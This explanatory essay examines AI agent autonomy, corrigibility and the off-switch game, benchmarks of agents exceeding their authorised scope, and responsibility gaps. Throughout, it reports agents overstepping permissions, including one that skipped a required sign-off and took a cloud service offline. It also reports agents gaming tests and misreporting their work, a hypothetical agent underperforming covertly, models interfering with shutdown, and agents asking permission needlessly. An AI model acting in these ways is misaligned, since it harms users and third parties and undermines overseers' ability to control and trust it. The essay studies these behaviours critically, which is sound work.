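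A person who delegates a task to an agent lets it make some of the choices. If a customer tells an agent to book any trip under $1,000, the agent picks the airline, time and seat that she would have picked if she had booked the flight herself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) considers this unavoidable, because people delegate in short instructions that leave most of the work undescribed. An agent asked to fix a piece of code has to decide which files to change, what counts as fixed and what to report afterwards.

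The argument is right that users give up choices to an autonomous system, but they don't always lose control by doing so. If an agent books a flight for a customer who doesn't care which airline she flies with, she has lost nothing she wanted to control. If she does care, she can name an airline or change the booking before she pays. She loses control only if the agent makes a choice that matters to her and she finds out too late to change it.

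AI agents have taken actions their users didn't ask for. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which was supposed to fix a bug, used an engineer's access rights to skip a required sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never dealt with Kiro and had no control over it.

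Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They also recorded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and high if it went ahead by itself between check-ins. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels. Agents went beyond what their users had asked in 170 of the 453 low-autonomy incidents and 91 of the 242 high-autonomy ones, about 38% in each group. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often agents fail at each level.

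The consequences did differ, and the high-autonomy incidents included harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and reverse depends on how much the agent does before a person is next involved. The same model on the same task can therefore be easy to control in one product and hard in another.

### The argument from goals

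An agent pursuing a goal has reason to avoid anything that would prevent it from reaching the goal, including being stopped. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot can have this reason without a survival instinct, because it can predict that the coffee will arrive if it keeps running but not if someone switches it off. Greater autonomy would give it more opportunities to act on this reason.

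*The Veto Variable* (2026) limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and regard human intervention as outside interference rather than as evidence about whether the goal was right.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let authorised people correct it, redirect it or switch it off, and it is harder to design than it sounds. *The shutdown problem* (2024) sets out the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent must not try to cause the pressing because a designer who made shutdown too attractive would get an agent that tried to provoke it. The paper proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

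### The off-switch game

Russell and his co-authors proposed making the agent unsure about what its goal should be. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do whatever is good for a particular person, but which does not know exactly what that is. The robot can take a planned action without asking, which includes disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can defer, by telling the person its plan and leaving the switch working while it waits.

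Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person judges correctly whether the action is good with probability r. The expected values are:

act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch off: 0

defer: 0.6 × 10r − 0.4 × 10(1 − r) = 10r − 4

If the person is always right, deferring is worth 6, because the robot gets the benefit of every good action and avoids every bad one. If the person is right 90% of the time, deferring is worth 5, and if the person decides by tossing a coin, it is worth 1. Deferring is better than acting only if the person is right more than 60% of the time.

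This threshold equals the robot's confidence that the action is good whenever that confidence is at least one half. If the confidence is q, acting is worth 20q − 10 and deferring is worth 10(q + r − 1), so deferring is better exactly when r is greater than q. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10r by deferring, so it never gains from deferring and does worse by deferring whenever the person might be wrong.

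Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch.

"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that machines are safer when they have an appropriate amount of uncertainty about their objectives, because an overconfident agent is difficult to correct and an underconfident one gets little done. In the paper's simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the person, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Keeping an agent deferential may therefore sacrifice more of its value when it has many options.

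The result weakens the argument from goals. A robot can pursue an outcome and still have reason to keep its off switch, provided it is uncertain which outcome people want and treats their judgment as better than its own.

### Objections to the off-switch result

Neth (2025) reports in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Russell sees the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI", but Neth argues that it depends on overly strong assumptions. One is that the robot interprets the person correctly. In Russell's example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If it asks, she will say yes 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

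Neth then has the assistant believe that the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5, so asking gains very little. If the assistant sometimes mistook a yes for a no and a no for a yes, an error rate of just over 1.2% would make booking without asking the better choice.

Another assumption is that the robot values information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, and the game relies on a version of this theorem. The theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, since the answer could mislead it. Neth adds that exact updating takes too much computation to be practical, so real agents would have to approximate it and could not be certain of updating correctly.

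Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from that source, and decide for itself.

The person in the game also knows as much as the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off. Suppose a coding agent knows that the files it is about to delete are backed up, but its owner does not. If the agent asked, she would stop it and be worse off. Letting the agent explain may not solve the problem, because the paper also finds that adding a limited channel of communication can make the best strategy less deferential.

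These objections remove the guarantee but do not show that agents will resist shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of the original conclusion, finding that when people reason imperfectly, an agent will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The game also may not describe present systems at all. As Neth notes, nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Researchers have tested some of these models by shutting them down mid-task, and a few have sometimes interfered with the shutdown.

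### Yampolskiy's case against full control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that no method will give people full control of advanced AI. He divides the methods into capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by confining it or adding a shut-off mechanism. He says this is at best a temporary measure for a superintelligence. Motivational control tries to design a system that has no goal of causing harm.

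Yampolskiy points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle, although computer scientists normally check whether a problem has a solution before trying to solve it. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and that this is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also work for easier ones. But easier cases may have solutions even if the hardest has none, and he accepts that some do. For example, a fixed noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable because people can verify its code. He leaves the cases in between, which include the agents people use now, for future work.

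The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled matters less than Yampolskiy suggests. Airlines control their aircraft well enough without a proof that nothing can go wrong. He could reply that investigators learn from each crash, whereas people may get only one chance with a superintelligence. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence before anyone builds one, but it doesn't establish that each increase in autonomy short of superintelligence reduces people's control.

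### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. He blames the popularity of the opposite view on scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's, which treat any increase in automation as a loss of human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends that designers usually aim for high levels of both.

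One of his examples is a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients, which designers could build in four ways:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the device works out a safe dose from sensors and medical data |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The device chooses every dose from sensor readings and the time of day |

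A serious weakness of the device that chooses every dose is that its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. In the design Shneiderman prefers, the patient supplies that information by squeezing the trigger. This device also explains why it limits the dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre.

His other examples are more familiar. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands. Its user sees the picture in advance and can tap on a face if the camera has focused on something else. A thermostat runs the heating to keep a room at the temperature its owner has chosen. People can stop a dishwasher to add a plate. Lift passengers choose a floor and the machinery does the rest, but firefighters can override it.

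Shneiderman allows for exceptions such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act before anyone could intervene. They therefore combine high automation with low human control and need especially careful design and testing. He also warns against excessive automation. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX were so confident in one automatic system that the manual did not mention it and pilots received no training in overriding it.

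The examples show that a system can be both automated and controllable, but most of them involve self-sufficiency, whereas the argument from delegation is about self-directedness. An agent that tidies an inbox has to work out what its owner would count as tidy, while a lift doesn't have to interpret what its buttons mean. Shneiderman himself places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier. He also says that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, and his claim is hard to test without them.

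### How often agents exceed their authorised scope

An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions a person has permitted it to take for a task. If agents reliably kept to this scope, people could leave them many decisions and still control the ones that mattered. Three benchmarks from 2026 tested whether agents do keep to it.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum but has not authorised it to post there. Every task has a permitted way to finish, nothing blocks the unauthorised action, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks a question. They ran each task with every combination of four models, two reasoning-effort settings and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

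Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used Z.ai's GLM 5.3. The tasks come from known failures and put agents under some pressure, so these rates do not estimate how often agents take such actions in everyday use. The count also leaves out any unauthorised actions that the researchers had not listed for the task.

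Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task and in about 20% of the runs in which they didn't. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate. On matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a job (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it did not. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This is the most direct evidence among these results on whether autonomy makes control harder, and it suggests that working without consultation does. But the agents chose when to consult the user, so the runs in which they did may have differed in other ways.

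*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks in which a client asks the agent to retrieve a hidden code but forbids the only kind of action that can reach it. An agent that respects the limits has to give up. The researchers also ran every task without the limits to find out how capable each model was.

The eight models broke the rules in 13% to 66% of the runs with limits. Caldwell and colleagues consider these rates upper bounds on what the agents would do if a permitted route existed. An AI judge identified many of the violations, and an expert who checked a sample agreed with 72% of those it had flagged. Correcting for the disagreement lowers the range to 4% to 62%.

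Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and broke the rules much less often. Without limits, Opus succeeded in 81% of runs and Sonnet in 71%. With limits, Opus broke the rules in 30% of runs and Sonnet in 66%. Within each of two other pairs, the models had identical capability scores, and their violation rates differed by only 10 or 11 percentage points, with overlapping margins of error.

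In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent that has everything it needs to draft a follow-up email might also search a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, models that completed more tasks also tended to overstep more often. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 27% of its tasks and overstepped in 3% of runs. The six models that completed more than 90% of their tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs.

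Agents did not usually have to overstep to complete a task, since on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without doing so. However, when a person checked 20 of the tasks, the permitted route was workable in only 70%. The limits also come partly from unstated professional norms, and some users might be happy for an agent to look up a little extra information.

| Benchmark | Is there a permitted route to the goal? | Share of runs with overstepping |
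|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 10.5% to 26.6%, by configuration |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes, on most tasks | 3% to 61%, by model |
| Caldwell and colleagues | No | 13% to 66%, by model |

In Cao and colleagues' results, more capable agents tended to be harder to control, but this relationship disappears among the best models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models each completed about 92% of their tasks, yet one overstepped in 43% of runs and the other in 61%. Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping across their 24 configurations.

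The two weakest models in ScopeBench also broke the fewest rules, probably because a very weak model seldom gets far enough to break them. Among competent models, other differences, perhaps in training, seem to affect rule-breaking more than capability does.

The software around a model, called a harness, also affects how often the model oversteps its limits. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with one harness and 18.9% with another. When Cao and colleagues tried a framework that separates planning from execution, one model's rate fell from 61% to 8%. However, among the runs in which that model stayed within its limits, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

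### What users complain about

To study failures from the user's perspective, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from Reddit communities about AI agents and used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of these descriptions, departed from an expected course (such as an agreed plan) in 11.5%, worked outside the task in 7.5%, and took consequential actions without asking in 4.2%. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress.

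Another 1.2% were about agents that asked for permission when they should have gone ahead. This is also a failure of control, because the agent keeps stopping after the user has told it to proceed. Complaints about acting without asking were more than three times as common as complaints about needless questions, but the failure itself may not have been, because someone who loses a database is more likely to write about it than someone who had to click "yes" again.

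Mittal and colleagues checked this by describing the failures to 73 experienced users. How often a failure appeared on Reddit did not correlate with how many of these users had experienced it. The participants also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on stepping in when something goes wrong.

Between January 2025 and June 2026, complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of all complaints. Models may have become better at following instructions. The share of complaints about wasted time and resources rose, so users may also have given agents longer tasks and found new things to complain about.

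### Cheating and covert underperformance

An agent can also stay within its permissions without doing the work its user wanted. It may cheat by appearing to complete a task without doing it as intended, which Mittal and colleagues found in 1.9% of their descriptions of failures. One agent was asked to get failing software tests to pass and set the tests to be skipped. Another was measured on how quickly it resolved customer support tickets and marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

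Complaints that agents misreported what they had done were more common, at 10.3%. One agent reported updating 15 files, but its user later found that one of them had not changed. Only four of the 17 experienced users who were asked about cheating had come across it, perhaps partly because cheating is hard to see. In general, more people had experienced the failures that they found easier to notice.

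Another way would be to do the work badly on purpose, or without real effort, and not mention it. Suppose a company gives an agent a set of coding tasks, and something about the tasks' stated purpose leads the agent to hold back. It completes a few and reports that the rest were too difficult.

Limiting the agent's permissions would not help, because the agent is doing too little rather than too much. Feedback would not help much either, since someone who saw only the poor results could reasonably conclude that the tasks were hard. To check whether difficulty was the cause, the company would have to give the agent equally difficult tasks with a different stated purpose and compare the results.

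The argument from goals doesn't cover this case, because the agent in that argument resists correction to finish its task. An open refusal would leave the company with more control, because its staff would know the work was not getting done and could change the task or give it to another agent.

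## Responsibility for what an autonomous system does

An agent that does its work badly may cost a company money for weeks before anyone notices. The company will then ask who is responsible, which could mean who caused the loss, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, or who has to pay.

### Four kinds of responsibility

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes causal, moral and role responsibility with the example of a scientist who drops a glass tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If a fly got in her eye and made her stumble, she is causally responsible, because she was part of the chain of events that led to the deaths. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means it would be fair to blame or punish her. She has a role responsibility whether or not she drops the tube, because it is her job to keep the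 laboratory safe.

Legal responsibility is what a court can enforce, such as a duty to pay compensation. It can differ from moral responsibility. For example, an employer may have to pay for damage an employee caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Yue and OpenClaw's developers both helped cause the loss of her emails, and the developers arguably had a role responsibility to provide a working stop command, but it doesn't follow that either deserves blame.

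The argument that autonomy leaves nobody responsible is about moral responsibility. In a true responsibility gap, an investigator who knew every fact would still find nobody to blame. This is different from not knowing whom to blame or how to divide the blame. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is to blame for dropping it, even if you never find out who. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people had made mistakes, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them.

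### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Suppose John presses a button on a gym wall. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John lacked control if somebody pushed him into the button, and knowledge if he thought it was a light switch.

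Controllability helps meet the control condition, because a user who can't stop an agent has little control over what it does next. Predictability helps meet the knowledge condition, because a user who can't foresee what an agent will do knows less about the consequences of switching it on. The two conditions overlap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists some philosophers who treat knowledge as part of control. Yue's case shows why, since a stop command she didn't know about gave her no control.

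Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to foresee to be blamed for a harm. Some think John deserves blame for the broken arm only if he believed Mary might break her arm. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The disagreement matters for AI agents because their users often know that something could go wrong without knowing what. Yue's weeks of testing suggest that she knew her agent could do damage, but not how.

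Ignorance does not always excuse people, either. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet without reading it, he may be to blame for not knowing what the button did. But the philosopher Michael Zimmerman and others argue that he is to blame only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. If he didn't, his blame must trace back to an earlier act that he knew was wrong, and there may not be one. By this reasoning, a developer who never thought of testing an agent has a better excuse than one who considered it and decided not to bother.

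Many philosophers find this too lenient. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems to deserve some blame, even though they didn't think of the allergy at the time. These philosophers hold that a person can be to blame if they should have known and were able to find out.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias applied the conditions of control and knowledge to machines that learn. He argued that the operator of an ordinary machine learns from the manual what to expect, and so has control over it. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and otherwise the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is.

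Matthias then imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own program since delivery. Nor is the mistake necessarily a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. His argument runs roughly as follows:

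1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control the particular actions of a machine that keeps learning while in use.
3. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which would leave society with the gap.

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about weapons by considering each possible culprit. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict everything a learning system will choose. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose its target. Punishing the aircraft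 would make sense only if it could suffer, which is hard to imagine. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes using such weapons would be unethical.

Matthias's second premise doesn't fit most of today's agents well. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so its developer can test the same model that customers will get. But the agent's behaviour depends on emails, web pages and saved notes that the developer has never seen. This makes individual actions hard to foresee, much as Matthias described, but the developer can still estimate how often the agent goes wrong and limit what it can do.

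Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap depends on a weapon being more than unpredictable. He concedes that a weapon that was autonomous only in being unpredictable might be enough like long-range artillery for its commander to be held responsible. A commander who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow's argument against blaming the commander applies to a machine that really chooses its own targets, perhaps for ends of its own. He also doubts that even very advanced AI would fully qualify as a moral agent.

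### Taking a known risk

Matthias's first premise is open to a more general objection. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure and couldn't have known that it would happen then. But the driver knew before setting off that a seizure was possible and could cause an accident, and chose to drive anyway. The driver is therefore responsible for taking the risk and for the resulting injury.

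The same reasoning applies to someone who deploys an agent. Suppose a shop lets an agent handle 10,000 refunds a month and knows from tests that it gets about one in 200 wrong. The shop can expect around 50 errors a month, even though it can't predict which customers they will affect. If it doesn't check the refunds or offer an easy way to complain, it can hardly claim that it didn't know customers would lose money.

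Taking a risk isn't always wrong. If the shop's human staff made twice as many errors as the agent, switching to the agent may have been the responsible choice. The shop would still have to answer for the agent's errors by explaining its decision and correcting them, but it might deserve little or no blame.

This reply works only if somebody knew of the risk or should have known. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain if the consequences were unforeseeable. How often such a gap arises depends on how specifically the harm has to be foreseeable. In Yue's case, it was foreseeable that the agent might delete the wrong emails, but an agent might one day cause a kind of harm that nobody had reason to consider.

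### Acting together with a machine

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that autonomous systems such as automated cars act in collaboration with people. A passenger chooses the car's destination, lawmakers set the traffic rules it follows, and somebody can take over from it or update its software. The machine may do most of the work, but Nyholm holds the people responsible.

He compares the use of a military robot to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work while an adult supervises. The adult is responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea. If a military robot appeared out of nowhere and joined a battle, there might be a true gap in responsibility. But real robots have commanders and engineers, so the harder question is which of these people is most responsible.

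Some philosophers doubt that today's AI has the abilities that collaboration requires. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because people are also responsible for how they use tools. A bigger problem is that a person assigned to supervise a system may have little actual control over it. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was on board. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, says the driver seems not to have had enough control to prevent the death.

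In Nyholm's account, control has at least five aspects: whether a thing follows a person's wishes, and whether that person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change it or switch it off. Different people may have different parts of this control. Yue could monitor her agent, and OpenClaw's developers could change its stop command, but neither had enough control in time. An investigator would have to ask what each of them could have done beforehand.

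### Liability without fault

The law can make someone pay for harm even if nobody deserves blame. Under strict liability, a person who was careful and could not have foreseen the particular accident still has to compensate the victim. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, generally has to pay for the harm it does, even if the cage was well built.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies a similar principle to software, including AI. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, although they normally have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers lost data unless the victim used it for professional purposes. However, it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity,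 so a European in Yue's position might have no claim against the volunteers behind an open-source agent.

Foresight still matters, because a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Pure strict liability would not allow this defence.

Strict liability determines who pays for harm and gives manufacturers a reason to prevent it, but it does not make anyone blameworthy. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, although a legislature can provide for compensation even when nobody is to blame. A victim's family might receive the money and still feel that nobody had been held responsible for the death.

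### Whether a remaining gap matters

Some harms already happen without anyone being to blame. Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Radio signals from Earth take 20 minutes to reach it, so nobody blames the technician at the controls, and society bears the loss.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap for AI need not be a disaster, because the purposes of blame can be served in other ways. One purpose is to prevent the same harm from happening again, and a programmer may be able to do that by fixing the system. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, and a funeral can also do that.

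The point about prevention is too optimistic. A programmer can fix a system without anyone being punished, but a company that is never held responsible for harm has less reason to pay for the fix, or to look for problems before an accident. A funeral honours the victim but does not tell the family why the person died, and Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

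Others dispute that responsibility should decide whether people may use autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some uses on the same assumptions about just war that Sparrow makes. They think the most important question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, for example between soldiers and civilians. On their view, a weapon that killed far fewer civilians might be acceptable even if nobody were at fault for some of the remaining deaths. But while fair distribution of risk is a reason to allow the weapon, it doesn't determine who is responsible if the weapon bombs a surrendering soldier.

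### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners concerned about autonomous weapons began calling for "meaningful human control" in the 2010s. Having a person approve every attack would be the obvious way to provide it, but Sparrow doubted that this would last, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. A person who approves a target may also depend on information about it from another AI.

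Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition of meaningful human control that doesn't require a person to operate the system. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that this person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

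They compare tracking to a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks only the temperature. To test whether a weapon tracks the reason "don't attack people who have surrendered", one would ask whether it would have held its fire if the soldiers had put up their hands. A weapon that recognised only uniforms would fail this test, even if every soldier it had attacked so far was still fighting.

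To turn the two conditions into something engineers can design for, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties:

- The system has explicit limits on where it can operate and on where it morally ought to, and it stays within them.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities.
- People have enough ability and authority to control the system to justify the responsibility they carry.
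- Records link each action of the AI to the human decisions behind it, and the people who made those decisions knew that they were responsible.

### A driver-assistance crash

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

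The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the relevant reasons, which included the safety of the couple by the road and the traffic rule behind the stop sign. It would have driven on whether or not anyone was standing there. It did respond to McGee's foot, but he was trying to find his phone and did not want to drive through the junction, so the car was not responding to his reasons.

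It is less clear whether the crash satisfies the tracing condition. McGee understood the traffic rules but believed that the car would brake for an obstacle. Tesla's engineers presumably understood Autopilot's limits much better. The crash may satisfy the condition, since the condition requires only one person with such understanding somewhere in the chain of design and use. This makes the condition look too easy to meet, because an engineer hundreds of miles away could do nothing about that junction in time.

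Examining the design properties reveals more of what went wrong. Tesla intended Autopilot mainly for motorways but let drivers use it on roads like this one. McGee misunderstood what the car could do. He had full authority to brake, but he had to be paying attention to do so, and people find it hard to stay alert when a machine does most of the driving. The victims' lawyers also had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla said it could not find.

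This supports the jury's decision to divide the responsibility, though it doesn't excuse McGee, who chose to take his eyes off the road. If only the driver could have been held responsible, he might have become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that was largely the system's.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its member states asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. The group's 2025 working text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful".

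The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. It began without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York, where no state has a veto.

### Dividing responsibility

When several people contribute to an outcome, it helps to have a way of measuring how much each contribution mattered. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one in 2004. To find a person's degree of responsibility, one counts the smallest number of other things, k, that would have to change before that person's choice decided the outcome:

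degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, one voter's choice would have mattered only if five others had switched sides, making the result 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of a fixed total.

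The sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise was more like the second vote. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning light. If closing the doors, checking them or fitting a light would each have been enough to save the ship, each omission has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records. The developer shipped it without a confirmation step that would have prevented the deletion. The agent also needed access to the records. The company that deployed it gave it access, and so did the employee using it, by entering her own password.

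| Party | What would have to change first | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | 1 |
| Deployer | The user doesn't share her password | 1/2 |
| User | The deployer doesn't give access | 1/2 |

If the agent's own choice to delete the records is added to the model as another necessary cause, the developer's degree of responsibility is still 1. So a machine's decision does not reduce a person's degree of responsibility just by coming between that person and the harm.

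A less attractive result is that the user's carelessness halves the deployer's responsibility, even though it doesn't change what the deployer did. If she had kept her password to herself, the deployer's degree of responsibility would have been 1.

These degrees measure how much a choice mattered but leave out what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore separately define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed when they acted. Suppose the deployer thought there was a 10% chance that the agent had no confirmation step, and had no idea that the user would share her password. The deployer's degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If the release notes clearly said there was no such step, one can instead use what the deployer should have believed, which raises the figure to 1.

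### How people assign blame to AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how an AI's degree of freedom affects people's judgments of a harm. In the main experiment, about 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the AI decides to hack. In the third, the AI decides both to pursue money, as a way of gaining influence, and to hack.

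Participants then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, deserved blame, and could have foreseen the outcome. Each cell below gives the user's average rating, then the AI's.

| What the AI decides | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 82, 62 | 87, 47 | 81, 52 |
| The means | 51, 80 | 50, 74 | 42, 69 |
| The means and the goal | 48, 78 | 49, 73 | 41, 69 |

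Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the means. They may have been reacting to the user's intentions as much as to the AI's freedom, because the user ordered a crime in the first version but asked for something harmless in the second. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that people see humans as less responsible when a machine is autonomous.

The other two versions allow a cleaner comparison because the user is innocent in both. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made no significant difference to how people judged the cause of the losses, and average blame ratings barely changed. The user still received a blame rating of 49 when the AI chose its own goal.

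People also judged humans and machines differently for the same action. In a follow-up, an AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to hack. People rated the AI roughly half as high for causality as they had rated a human user who had given the same instruction.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants considered the developer an important cause, and they judged developers who ignored a danger found in tests similarly to developers who never ran the tests. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI.

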